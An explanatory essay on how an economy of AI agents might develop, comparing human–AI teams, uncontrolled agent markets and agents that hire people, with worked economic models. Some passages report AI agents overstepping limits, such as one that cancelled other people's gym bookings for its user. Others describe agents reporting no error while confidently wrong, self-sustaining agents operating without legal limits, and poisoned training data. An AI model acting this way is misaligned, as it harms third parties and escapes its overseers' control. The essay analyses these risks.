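# Three paths for an economy of AI agents: human–AI teams, uncontrolled agent markets, and machines that hire people

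## What an agent economy is, and three ways it could develop

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, using tools, accounts or money, with little instruction along the way. For example, a chatbot can answer a question about flights, while an agent with the traveller's dates and payment card can find a flight, buy it, and change it when a meeting moves. The agent economy is the economic activity in which agents choose, buy, sell, hire or negotiate. It is small in late 2026, but large AI, retail and payments companies are building for it.

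*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025), a survey of open questions for economists, borrows an example from the AI executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which an agent is told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The agent would need a plan, as well as suppliers, advertisers and customers who would deal with it as a party to a transaction.

Delegation means handing a task to someone else along with some freedom over how to do it. Its central difficulty, as economists have long known, is that no contract covers every case. Hadfield and Koh see the same gap in AI. A developer trains an agent towards a goal but cannot write down everything that matters to the user, so the agent may be very good at pursuing something slightly different from what the user wanted. Verification, which means checking that whoever took on the work did it properly, is therefore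 important.

An agent can also delegate work it has been given. A super-agent is an agent that can run a whole project and hand parts of it to other agents and to people, though some companies use the word for any general-purpose assistant they sell. Hadfield and Koh describe OpenAI's five-stage scheme of AI development, in which agents at stage three act for several days on a user's behalf and systems at stage five function as entire organisations. A super-agent falls somewhere between these two stages.

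### How long a job an agent can finish

The best-known measure of what agents can do alone comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the 50% time horizon: the length of task, in the time a human expert needs for it, at which a model succeeds half the time. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, ran the models on the same tasks, and fitted a curve of the form

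p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

where t is the human time for a task, p the model's chance of completing it, β the steepness of the curve and h the horizon. When t equals h the exponent is zero and p is one half. Models such as OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes.

By November 2026 the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The test tasks changed between the two measurements. METR had warned in May that its old tasks gave unreliable figures above 16 hours, and the November update added much longer ones.

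A horizon of 27 hours describes how long the tasks take people, not how long an agent works unattended. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the agent with a newcomer, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project, rather than an employee who knows it well. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and their instructions are complete enough for a program to mark the answer. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

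Organising an event or running a shop is much messier than that, so figures from messier work are a better guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents working alone succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by kind of task, with agents succeeding at 79% of jobs monitoring training runs and 25% of those writing code to serve models to users. By these figures, agents succeed half the time on tasks of around two to four hours, roughly a tenth of METR's figure.

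In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that benchmarks favour tasks a machine can mark and so overstate what agents do in real workplaces, and that the gap between forecast and practice is growing. OpenAI's tasks also depend on knowledge of the company, which METR's deliberately leave out, but most paid work depends on such knowledge too. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI capability. Similarly, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

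Naam's objection is strong against reading the 27-hour figure as a claim about jobs in general. It is weaker against the trend, because OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, and those tasks are the sort of work Naam prefers as evidence.

### How agents pay and make contracts

An agent that can plan a purchase still needs a way to pay for it. On 13 November 2026 OpenAI opened ChatGPT Wallet to a limited group of American subscribers. The agent finds the product and fills in the order. The user checks the items, amount and card, then confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. A substitute number hides the real card number from both the agent and the shop. The Polish article *OpenAI i Google pozwalają agentom AI płacić za zakupy* (2026) describes this arrangement and a looser one that Walmart announced in October. Under Walmart's system, each agent gets its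 own profile on the customer's account. The customer approves every purchase by default but may let the agent spend up to a limit, such as $50, $100 or $200. Walmart blocks agents that break its rules.

Machines need a cheaper way than cards to pay each other. The x402 payment protocol lets an agent pay a seller directly in stablecoins, digital tokens whose issuers aim to keep them worth one dollar. Coin Turk's *AI alışveriş ajanları satışlarda yüzde 1 eşiğini aşamadı* cites data from the firm Allium showing that agents made 68.3 million payments on blockchains in the third quarter of 2026, worth $3.7 million in total, or about five cents each.

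Contracts are harder than payments. An agent is not a legal person and cannot owe money, so someone else must be responsible for what it agrees to. Banks have begun to set their own rules. According to Inc. Russia (2026), Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November make customers responsible for the agents they authorise, and JPMorgan Chase forbids outside agents to log in with a customer's credentials.

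Purchases by AI agents are growing fast from almost nothing. Daily spending through the agent wallet of Stripe, a payments company, rose nearly eightyfold between early September and mid-November, Inc. Russia reports, though Stripe does not publish the sums. Agents placed some 500 of the roughly 320 million Uber rides and orders in the last week of October. Over the Black Friday period, the fraud-prevention firm Accertify saw agents place orders at 55% of the retailers it studied, but they made well under 1% of all purchases, according to Coin Turk. Only 31% of shoppers surveyed by the identity-management company Okta said they were likely to let an agent complete a purchase without review, according to Digiday's *In Graphic Detail* (2026). In ordinary shopping a person still makes the final decision, largely because the companies that built the wallets added a confirmation screen. They could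 remove it, and OpenAI has said that users will later be able to set limits within which agents buy more freely.

### Markets by default and by design

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at Google DeepMind before most of these pieces existed, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents deal with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An agent economy is intentional if somebody designs it, or emergent if it develops as more people use agents. Its permeability is the degree to which it and the human economy outside affect each other.

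Their holiday example shows what permeability involves. Two travellers want the same room on the same night, one mainly for the beach and the other for public transport, and each has an agent. The agents bargain until one gives way. The other pays it in a virtual currency, which it can spend later on a request that matters more to its own user. If that currency circulates only among agents, a collapse in its value stays mostly among agents. If anyone can change it freely into dollars, the collapse reaches people's savings. Tomašev and colleagues have in mind the flash crash of 2010, when automated trading apparently made the stock market fall faster than any human could react.

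They expect the default to be emergent and permeable, which they note would amount to agents simply joining the existing economy. The reason is a collective action problem. No single company or government sets the degree of permeability, because it results from everyone's choices, and a firm that seals off its agents while others do not loses business for little gain in safety. They don't want a complete seal either, because it would make the agent economy useless. They want people to choose the degree of permeability for each sector before it becomes fixed by habit.

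The wallets of 2026 mostly match that expectation, since they connect agents directly to ordinary cards and shops. But the spending caps, confirmation screens and banks' bans are a kind of deliberate design, though each company chose its own controls for its own reasons and no one has planned the whole system.

Which agents may trade with each other is a separate question from permeability. *The Agentic Economy* (Rothschild, Mobius and colleagues at Microsoft Research, 2025) imagines an assistant agent for every consumer and a service agent for every business, and considers which of them may communicate. In an "agentic walled garden", a large company admits only the agents it approves, much as an app store does. It can keep out frauds and insure customers against mistakes, but it can also take a large cut. In an open "web of agents", any agent may deal with any other. This invites competition,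 but buyers need another way to find sellers and judge whether to trust them. Amazon has taken the walled approach by blocking Meta's shopping agent, Muse, from its site. Its shop is highly permeable, because it sells real goods for real money, but it is closed to agents Amazon does not want.

### Three paths and a trade fair

An agent economy could develop along three paths, and three questions separate them: who decides, who checks, and who may enter the market.

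| Path | Who decides | Who checks | Who may enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human–AI teams | A person makes the choices that matter; agents prepare and carry them out | That person or a colleague, before the result goes out | Agents that a firm or person has picked and can drop |
| Uncontrolled agent markets | Whoever launched the agent, and often nobody afterwards | Nobody reliably | Any agent, with no proof of who runs it |
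| AI-directed labour | A super-agent, within a goal and budget from its owner | The super-agent checks the workers; the owner sees the results | People who accept the agent's terms, and other agents it hires |

Suppose a regional association of furniture makers wants to hold a two-day trade fair with sixty stands. Someone has to rent a hall, insure the event, draw a floor plan, find stand builders, a caterer and stewards, sell tickets, and answer several hundred emails from exhibitors.

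With a human–AI team, the association's organiser keeps the job. Agents draft the emails, compare the caterers' quotes and produce six versions of the floor plan. The organiser visits the hall, sees that the best-looking plan blocks a loading door, moves two exhibitors who are not on speaking terms, and signs the contracts. If the fair goes better than the organiser could have managed alone, that is augmentation. If it also goes better than the agents could have managed without the organiser, that is complementarity, and people in the field call the pair a centaur team. Many arrangements achieve augmentation without complementarity.

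In an uncontrolled agent market, the organiser sends an agent to find stand builders, and forty agents reply. The three cheapest have copied their references from a real firm, and nobody can find out who operates them. An honest contractor pays for insurance and fire-resistant panels, so its bid is higher and it loses. After a few seasons it stops bidding. Economists call this adverse selection: good sellers leave because buyers cannot tell them from bad ones and will pay only for average quality. The winning agent may take the association's deposit and disappear. Or it may deliver panels that burn and hurt visitors, who had no part in the deal. Economists call this kind of harm to outsiders an external cost. If the agent earns enough to pay for its own computing, there may be no operator to sue.

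Under AI-directed labour, the association gives a super-agent the date and the budget. The super-agent negotiates for the hall, takes on another agent to sell tickets, and advertises shifts for eight builders and four stewards. It tells them which stands to put up and in what order, requires a photograph of each one, and releases the pay when the photograph matches the plan. The treasurer signs the hall contract, because a person has to, and otherwise reads a weekly summary. The super-agent is not necessarily unsafe, and it may pay promptly and schedule fairly. But a steward with a problem the instructions do not cover has no human manager to ask, and the person legally responsible for the fair has less information about it than the super-agent has.

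The three paths can coexist, in different trades or within the same fair. An organiser and an agent might plan the programme together while a super-agent schedules the stewards and unidentified bots resell the tickets. The paths can also interact. A super-agent that hires from an uncontrolled market, for example, gets its low prices but also its fraud. In Tomašev and colleagues' terms, an uncontrolled agent market is the emergent, permeable economy without guardrails, whereas human–AI teams and AI-directed labour could each develop by accident or by design.

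### What a scenario is, and what earlier ones leave out

The three paths are scenarios. A scenario is a consistent story based on stated conditions. Unlike a forecast, it makes no claim about how likely those conditions are. Shell made the method famous in the 1970s by working out in advance what the company would do if oil became scarce and expensive. Scenario writers usually choose a few important uncertainties, called axes, and write one story for each plausible combination. They have to keep each story consistent. For example, a writer who imagines agents running whole projects while people earn good money checking them has to explain why the agents cannot do the checking.

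Most scenario work on AI has used other variables. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) builds its scenarios from two, the pace of AI progress and the readiness of the workforce. One of its four futures, the "co-pilot economy", is close to the path of human–AI teams. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, has written five scenarios for advanced AI, which differ mainly in how fast the technology advances and whether companies, rival states or cooperating states steer it.

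These axes are sensible for a labour ministry or a foreign ministry, but neither set covers whether agents themselves buy and employ, which hides some differences. Fast progress with a well-prepared workforce could mean skilled people directing agents or taking instructions from them. An uncontrolled agent market does not need fast progress, because quite modest systems can fake references and steal deposits.

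### Where the proponents part

People who expect different paths disagree mainly about three things. One is how long human judgement will keep improving the result. Those who expect teams to last think it will continue to do so, while those who expect AI-directed labour think this advantage will run out trade by trade. Tests such as the Remote Labor Index, which gives agents real freelance projects, bear directly on this dispute. People could still have work even if their judgement no longer helped. Under AI-directed labour, the fair still needs the stand builders to lift the panels.

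Another question is whether unsafe agents will outcompete safe ones. That depends on whether buyers can tell them apart, and on who bears the loss when buyers get it wrong. The arrangements in place in late 2026 have conflicting effects. Walmart's profiles let a shop see which agent made each purchase and block the bad ones. Wells Fargo's terms put the loss on customers, which gives them a new reason to be careful, but they are often badly placed to judge the software.

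The last question is whether people gain when machines hire them. Agents already do a little hiring, through RentAHuman, a website where they can hire people for physical errands, and at Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that an AI agent runs with human staff. A builder who can turn the super-agent down and work for someone else has one more offer than before and is at worst no poorer. But if agents become the main buyers of labour in a trade, refusing to work for them may mean giving up most of the available work.

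## The case that people and AI agents will keep working as teams

In the furniture fair example, the organiser who works with agents contributes by visiting the hall and seeing that the best-looking floor plan blocks a loading door. Several well-known economists and computer scientists expect such contributions to stay valuable for a long time, even as agents take over most of the surrounding work.

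Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, address the objection that an AI able to act like an expert could replace experts. They accept that it will in some cases, but think that in many more, "AI will prove more effective at collaboration than at automation". They reason that a tool that replaces a person has to work almost perfectly almost every time, while one that helps a person only has to leave that person better off, as a stethoscope does for a doctor. Because AI learns from examples instead of following fixed rules, it also gives better advice in unusual cases than older software could, but it is less trustworthy when it acts alone.

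In *The Turing Trap* (2022), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson argues that most of the value economies have created since ancient times came from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. On this view, a firm that only automates existing jobs is pursuing the smaller gain.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) go further in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*. The two computer scientists regard AI as a "normal technology" that people can keep under control through ordinary institutions such as law. They divide software development, and most other knowledge work, into deciding what to make, making it, and delivering it, which includes checking it and taking responsibility for it. AI has already shrunk the making stage, but they argue that deciding and delivering resist automation "in a way that will not be overcome by capability improvements alone".

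The economists' claim is more conditional. Acemoglu and colleagues think firms see more profit in automating expertise than in extending it, so the market will build too few collaborative tools without new policy. They also show that working alongside an AI may not amount to collaboration. One of their hypothetical tools guides anyone with a screwdriver through an aircraft repair. The mechanic only does the looking and the manual work, which is close to AI-directed labour, and pay falls. Another tool suggests tests and procedures to a trained mechanic, who can then take on harder repairs. But this tool also hurts experienced mechanics, because it lets novices compete with them. The economist Joshua Gans has complained that the paper doesn't make clear what "pro-worker AI" is.

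The case for lasting teams rests on five mechanisms, which depend on different conditions.

### The weakest step

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer modeled production in which every step has to go well for the product to be worth anything. He named the model after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's model to jobs that AI can partly do.

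Suppose organising the fair takes ten steps, and one failure ruins it. Agents have a 0.99 chance of success on each of nine steps, but only a 0.5 chance on the tenth, checking the plans against the real hall. The chance that everything works is 0.99⁹ × 0.5, or about 0.46. A person who raises the chance on the last step to 0.95 brings the total to 0.87. If the agents had only a 0.8 chance on each of the other nine steps, the same person would raise the total only from 0.07 to 0.13. So the person's contribution grows from 6 percentage points to 41 as the agents improve at the other steps. Agents' abilities do seem uneven in this way, judging by their results on OpenAI's own research tasks.

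Gans and Goldfarb add a "focus" effect, which Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out step by step. A worker has h hours to spread over n tasks, and the quality of each is a × (hours spent on it), where a is the worker's skill. Output is the product of all the qualities. If machines take over k tasks and do them at quality θ, the worker can spend the freed hours on the rest. Output then rises if

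θ > (ah/n) × ((n − k)/n)^((n − k)/k)

The term ah/n is the quality the worker achieved on each task before automation. With ten tasks, nine of them automated, the other term is about 0.77. The product therefore improves if the machine does those nine tasks at more than about 77% of the worker's old standard, because the worker now has ten times as long for the tenth. The threshold is this low because the model assumes that quality rises in proportion to time, but ten hours spent on a floor plan rarely make it ten times as good as one hour does. Where extra time helps less, the machine has to come closer to the worker's old standard.

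The argument also depends on the person staying clearly better at some step. If agents reach 0.94 on the tenth step, a person at 0.95 adds less than one percentage point. Firms also have more reason to automate a worker's remaining tasks as fewer are left. In Imas's example, spending $10 million to automate one task saves the whole salary if it is the only task left, but not if nineteen others still need the worker. A reader commenting on the essay concluded that such workers become more and more valuable until, suddenly, they are not. Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* takes its title from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that people will do whatever tenth of a job remains. Gans accepts that the effect on wages becomes harder to predict once full automation is credible.

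AI may take over a step in a job even when people still do that step better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work as a sequence of steps in which AI can run several neighbouring steps as one "chain". If a person does the fourth of six steps slightly better than AI, using that person means breaking the chain and handing the work from AI to the person and back, so it can be cheaper to let the AI do that step too. Existing patterns of use fit the model, since AI is more likely to do a step when it also does the steps on either side. People would keep the steps they do much better than AI, but would often lose those they do only slightly better.

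The economist Pascual Restrepo doubts that bottlenecks will protect people. In his framework, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the economy eventually automates every task that is essential to growth. People keep the work that growth can do without, such as hospitality or crafts, because replacing them there would not justify the computing power. Automating the essential tasks could take a long time, though. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, find that even when their model economy ends up fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power law, so each halving takes longer than the one before. That would give teams time, but wages in the model stagnate in the long run while output explodes.

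### The cost of checking

Agents can draft a contract in seconds, but the person who has to approve it reads no faster than before. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of the whole economy on this difference. They write the cost of automating a task as

c_A = H / (K × (A + P))

where H measures how complicated the task is, K is computing power, A is public knowledge and P is a firm's private data. The cost of verifying the result is

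c_H = w × t / S

where t is the time before a mistake shows itself, S is the checker's experience and w is the checker's wage. Doubling the computing power halves the first cost and leaves the second where it was. Better checkers do not necessarily help either, because their wages may rise faster than their speed. If someone with four times the experience needs a quarter of the time but charges eight times as much per hour, the check costs twice as much.

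Checking would matter less if agents failed predictably. But Kapoor and Narayanan co-wrote another paper proposing that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy because reliability lags behind, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026). A supervisor who cannot tell in advance which results will be wrong has to check more of them. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study of 100,000 developers in which agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more software releases. The gap could arise because checking and deciding slow releases, or because much of the extra code was not worth releasing.

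Catalini and colleagues, however, call the present reliance on human checkers "dynamically unstable". Junior staff used to learn judgement by doing routine work, and when agents do that work, fewer people learn to check it. A firm may also release work unchecked if verification costs more than it is willing to spend, and Catalini and colleagues expect this to be common wherever the firm would not bear the cost of failure. The gap between the two costs therefore leads to teams where liability is strict, as it often is in medicine or finance, but elsewhere it can lead to an uncontrolled market.

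Agents are also learning to check work. Some checks are easy to automate because a result can be simple to test even when it was hard to find, as with a mathematical proof. The theory counts any check that a machine can run as ordinary work that agents can do. Human verification is then whatever machines cannot yet measure, so it is nearly true by definition that people remain necessary for it. The definition does not determine how much verification is left for people, which is what matters.

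Catalini and colleagues reply that using one AI to check another gives false confidence, because the two are likely to share blind spots. Suppose an agent gets 5 jobs in 100 wrong, and a second agent catches nine in ten ordinary errors. If all the errors are ordinary, one bad job in 200 gets through. But if the second agent resembles the first and misses six in ten of its mistakes, three in 100 get through, while the firm still believes the rate is one in 200. This is a good reason to want a different kind of checker, which could be a person, an agent trained on other data, or a camera in the hall. Either of the last two may be cheaper than a person.

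### What nobody wrote down

The organiser also moved two exhibitors who were not on speaking terms. The quarrel was not recorded in any document, and neither exhibitor would put it in an email. The economist Luis Garicano, in Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job*, argues that much of management consists of settling conflicts like this one. A building contract gives the delivery date, but it does not say who goes first when the electrician and the plumber need the same wall on the same day. Whoever decides must know things that the people involved prefer not to share because doing so would weaken their bargaining position.

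Garicano also argues that firms buy bundles of tasks rather than single tasks, and that AI displaces people only where a bundle is easy to split. Booking flights was easy to separate from the rest of a travel agent's job. An accountant's tasks, such as interpreting tax law for a particular client, signing the audit and carrying the legal risk, are harder to separate, and the United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, more than a decade after researchers put the chance of automating their job at 94%. A customer-service company in Hangzhou has used its own specialised model for two years but still needs people to notice what a caller is not saying. One of its managers said that splitting the delicate parts of calls from the routine ones would mean switching between AI and staff too often.

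Here a person keeps the whole call because splitting it with an AI would require a handover. Demirer and colleagues' chains show that avoiding handovers could also be a reason to give the AI the whole call, once it handles the delicate part tolerably well.

This mechanism depends on the knowledge staying unwritten, and experts are paid to write it down. Each time an expert corrects an agent, the correction becomes training data that makes the expert easier to replace, which Catalini and colleagues call the codifier's curse. A single expert who refuses loses the fee and barely slows the process, because others will supply the data. Experts keep some protection because people with something to protect will mislead an agent as readily as they mislead a manager. In *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, a comment on Hadfield and Koh's survey, Bryan (2025) gives the example of a worker who hides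 from a purchasing agent how much a new component would speed up the job. Exhibitors also find new things to quarrel about every year, so last year's record helps an agent only a little. These obstacles protect people who know the other parties well, but do much less for a specialist whose judgement shows up in files that an agent can read.

### Someone to answer for it

Agents could negotiate contracts far more detailed than any people write. Bryan asks who would sign a 20,000-page contract, and whether that person should be liable for terms that nobody could read and understand. Garicano answers that a human has to hold the final authority, because an AI cannot be sued and a company cannot make a fresh start by publicly firing it. People also accept decisions they dislike more easily when they can blame the person who made them.

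Better agents would not change this, so technical progress is less likely to weaken accountability than the other four mechanisms. Accountability depends on institutions instead. Garicano accepts that AI could in principle acquire the necessary standing, but company registers, professional licences and courts took centuries to develop for people, and nothing equivalent exists for agents.

Still, somebody can be answerable for work without taking part in it. A manufacturer pays for a faulty kettle even though none of its employees were in the kitchen. Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell agents' work with a guarantee, competing on how much risk they can insure. For the fair, the software company would promise to pay if the plan blocked a door, and the organiser might not need to check the plan. Such companies would still want experts to check samples, because they could not price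 the risk otherwise. That would employ a few people, but the organiser's job at the fair might disappear.

### Cheaper work and more of it

When AI makes a service cheaper, customers may buy so much more of it that the trade needs more people than before. The effect depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. Suppose AI multiplies each worker's output by g, prices fall in proportion, and the elasticity is e. The number of workers needed then changes by a factor of

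g^(e − 1)

If output per worker doubles, the trade needs about 41% more people when the elasticity of demand is 1.5, and 29% fewer when it is 0.5. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that demand for software is highly elastic, because the amount people use has grown enormously as it has become cheaper and shows no sign of levelling off. Farming needed fewer workers as it became more productive, since people can only eat so much.

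So far, the evidence from software is less favourable than the theory. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers in the United States was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than they would expect without AI. The study leaves out the self-employed, who may account for part of the gap. The history of travel agents suggests that teams could survive with far fewer people. Garicano reports that their employment is more than 60% below its peak, that those who remain have moved to luxury trips and planning fees, and that average pay at travel agencies has risen from 87% to 99% of the private-sector average.

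Rising demand can create more human jobs only while each extra unit of output needs some human work. If agents can do and check the whole job, cheaper fairs would mean more fairs but not more organisers. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the point at which agents can do the whole job keeps moving further away. Once everyone can delegate a decision to AI, doing so gives no one an advantage, and people move on to harder decisions about more complicated products. This has been true of software for decades. Their reply depends on people staying better than agents at the harder decisions, which is the matter in dispute.

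### Kept for the result, or kept because someone insists

The weakest-step argument, the cost of checking and unwritten knowledge all give a firm a reason to keep people because the work comes out better, while accountability is a reason to keep them even if it doesn't. The two kinds of reason are easy to confuse because they lead to the same organisation chart. A simple way to tell them apart is to ask whether the firm would still employ the person if the law, its insurer and its customers no longer cared whether a human was accountable.

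Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to both results and accountability. They argue that today's AI is too unreliable for a team to release important code without understanding it. They add that even if the technical barriers go away, societies can choose to keep people accountable through norms, law and policy. This second argument answers the objection that agents will learn to check, but it no longer requires the pair to outperform the AI working alone, so the arrangement may not be a centaur team.

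Lawmakers in the United States have begun to make this choice. *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age?* (Khan, 2026) describes a surge of state laws and bills that require a "human in the loop", meaning a person who takes part in an automated decision. Some require very little human involvement. A Virginia law only bars AI from making critical criminal-justice decisions without a human involved, and some bills let a business avoid disclosing that it used AI if there was any human review. Others would give workers the right to override the system, or reserve particular tasks for them, as an Illinois bill would for nursing assessments.

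The value of requiring human review depends on how well people do it. A doctor who has two minutes to review each refusal of treatment will probably approve what the software suggests. Khan uses the researcher Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system fails, as the crumple zone of a car absorbs the force of a crash. Such a job can last for years even if the worker improves nothing.

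Customers can insist on people too. Garicano cites experiments by Alex Imas and Graelin Mandel in which the extra amount people would pay for a scarce good fell by half when a machine had made it. Competition erodes this kind of demand less easily than it erodes a legal rule. A firm in another country can undercut a rival that has to pay human reviewers, but it cannot undercut a maker of handmade chairs by using machines, because the customers want chairs made by a person.

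Some proposed rules would require the person to contribute something. A California bill on hiring, firing and promotion would make the human reviewer collect independent evidence about the worker instead of just reading the algorithm's recommendation, so the reviewer would know things the software did not.

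## The case that unsafe agents will crowd out safe ones

A firm that pays a reviewer to collect independent evidence has higher costs than a rival that lets its agents act alone. If customers cannot see the difference, or if the agents' mistakes hurt somebody else, the rival can undercut it. Several researchers think unsafe agents will crowd out safe ones in this way unless somebody steps in. An unsafe agent is one likely to harm its user or other people through error, deception, weak security or a harmful goal.

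The security expert Bruce Schneier described how insecure products crowd out secure ones in *A Security Market for Lemons* (2007), long before anyone sold AI agents. His first example is the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it, but the website Tweakers found that it erased nothing and did not encrypt its contents. Schneier admitted that he could not tell whether a rival maker's stick was any better. Secure design and testing take time, so a less secure product costs less, reaches the shops sooner and has more features. Buyers who cannot compare security choose by those things instead. In *AI and Trust* (2025), Schneier thinks government has to create the incentive for trustworthy AI through regulation.

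Others have similar worries. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey for the Cooperative AI Foundation, expect agents that act on their own to have a competitive advantage over systems that keep a person in the loop, which is nearly the opposite of what defenders of human–AI teams expect. *The Agentic Clusterfuck*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a free agent just good enough to pay for its own computing and make a modest profit. People would then launch huge numbers of them, and the ones without legal or ethical limits might earn the most. The essay puts the chance of something like this happening in the next few years at about 35%. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents able to keep themselves running are a near-term possibility. None of these writers calls the outcome certain, and Hammond and colleagues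 describe risks without forecasting them.

The arguments draw on four conditions: buyers cannot see quality, the harm falls on outsiders, almost anyone can enter the market, and some agents earn enough to cover their own costs. The arguments also assume that safety costs money. Unsafe agents have no advantage where a safe agent is the cheapest to supply.

### Buyers who cannot tell the difference

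Suppose the furniture makers' association wants an agent to sell tickets for its fair. A safe agent is worth $100 to the association. An unsafe one, which sometimes loses orders or ticket money, is worth $40. The safe agent's supplier spends $80 on computing, testing and staff who deal with mistakes, and the unsafe agent's supplier spends $20. If the association could tell the agents apart, both could sell, and each sale would create $20 of value.

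But the organiser cannot tell them apart. If half the agents are safe, one picked at random is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = $70 on average, and a sensible organiser will not pay more. At that price the suppliers of safe agents lose $10 on every sale, so they leave. Only unsafe agents remain, and once buyers realise this they offer $40 at most. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using second-hand cars, and the bad cars are the "lemons" in Schneier's title.

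If a share q of the agents is safe, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60q dollars. Safe suppliers stay only if

40 + 60q ≥ 80, which means q ≥ 2/3

So safe agents stay on the market only if they make up at least two thirds of it. If better tools cut the cost of a safe agent from $80 to $50, that threshold would fall to one in six.

Even a market above the threshold is fragile. With 80% safe agents the price is $88, so a safe supplier makes $8 on each sale and an unsafe one makes $68. A safe supplier that stops testing still gets $88, because buyers see no change. Skipping the tests adds $60 to the profit on each sale, whatever the price, and each supplier that does it lowers the share of safe agents.

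Agents already face this problem when they delegate to each other. Two common protocols, the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, let an agent publish a list of skills that other agents can call. The entry explains how to make a request but not how often the answer is right, so a reliable agent and a poor one can publish the same entry. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reviews a contract and delegates the summary of the clauses on who compensates whom to an agent from a public directory. The second agent runs on a cheap model and confuses the parties, but it writes fluent legal prose and reports no error. Mittal calls this failure "confident-wrong". It can happen without dishonesty, because the agent's description of itself comes from the same unreliable model. As in the O-ring model, errors compound along a chain. If three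 agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and their errors are independent, the final answer is right only 61% of the time.

Mittal proves that when advertising is free and nobody verifies it, buyers have to treat all suppliers alike, so no supplier gains by paying for reliability. Reliable suppliers can stand out only if faking competence costs more than it earns. Mittal also ran a simulation in which reliable suppliers succeed 92% of the time and unreliable ones 55%. Half the suppliers start out reliable, and without verification nearly all of them stop investing in reliability within a few rounds. Mittal chose the success rates and the starting share, so the simulation illustrates the proof but is not evidence of how quickly a real market would decline.

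Sometimes the supplier does not know the agent's quality either. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem* (2025) describes how attackers can poison a model's training data and exploit the weakness years later, without any audit being able to find it in the meantime. Adverse selection strictly requires sellers to know more than buyers, but a supplier that is unsure whether its agent is safe still knows whether it spent $80 or $20, and at a single market price the one that spent less does better.

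### Harm to somebody else

In 2026 an AI agent got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's bookings. Raghavan and Schneier (2026), in *AIs as Modern Genies*, use the case to show how an agent can do what someone asked in a way nobody intended. This is a problem for a market because the user got the place, and a customer who knew exactly how the agent worked might even prefer it to one that left other people's bookings alone.

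Now suppose the organiser knows everything about two ticket agents that sell equally well and are worth $100 each. One costs $80 to supply. The other costs $20 but has weak security, so there is a 1% chance that thieves will use it to steal visitors' card details, and the visitors would bear the loss. If competition brings prices down to cost, the organiser saves $60 by choosing the insecure agent. Certification does not help, because a certificate would only confirm what the organiser already knows. It could matter if someone else acted on it, for example if the hall refused uncertified agents, but then the organiser would be responding to the hall's rule rather than to the information in the certificate.

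To change the organiser's choice through the price, a court or a law has to make the supplier pay for the harm. The insecure agent stops being cheaper when

20 + p × D ≥ 80

where p is the chance of harm and D the damages. Expected liability has to reach $60 per agent, and at a 1% chance of harm that means damages of $6,000. This assumes that the victims always win. If they manage to identify the supplier and win in only one case out of four, the damages have to be $24,000. A supplier with $1,500 to its name cannot pay more than that whatever the court orders, so its expected liability is $15 at most and it can still sell its agent for $35.

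The cheaper agent can also win for good reasons. If a theft does $3,000 of damage, a supplier that always compensates the victims has an expected cost of $20 + $30 = $50, still less than the safe agent's $80. Many economists would leave the cheaper agent on the market, since spending $60 on safety would prevent only $30 of expected harm. Crowding out is a problem for society when the expected harm exceeds the saving and the supplier does not pay for it, or when money cannot make up for the harm.

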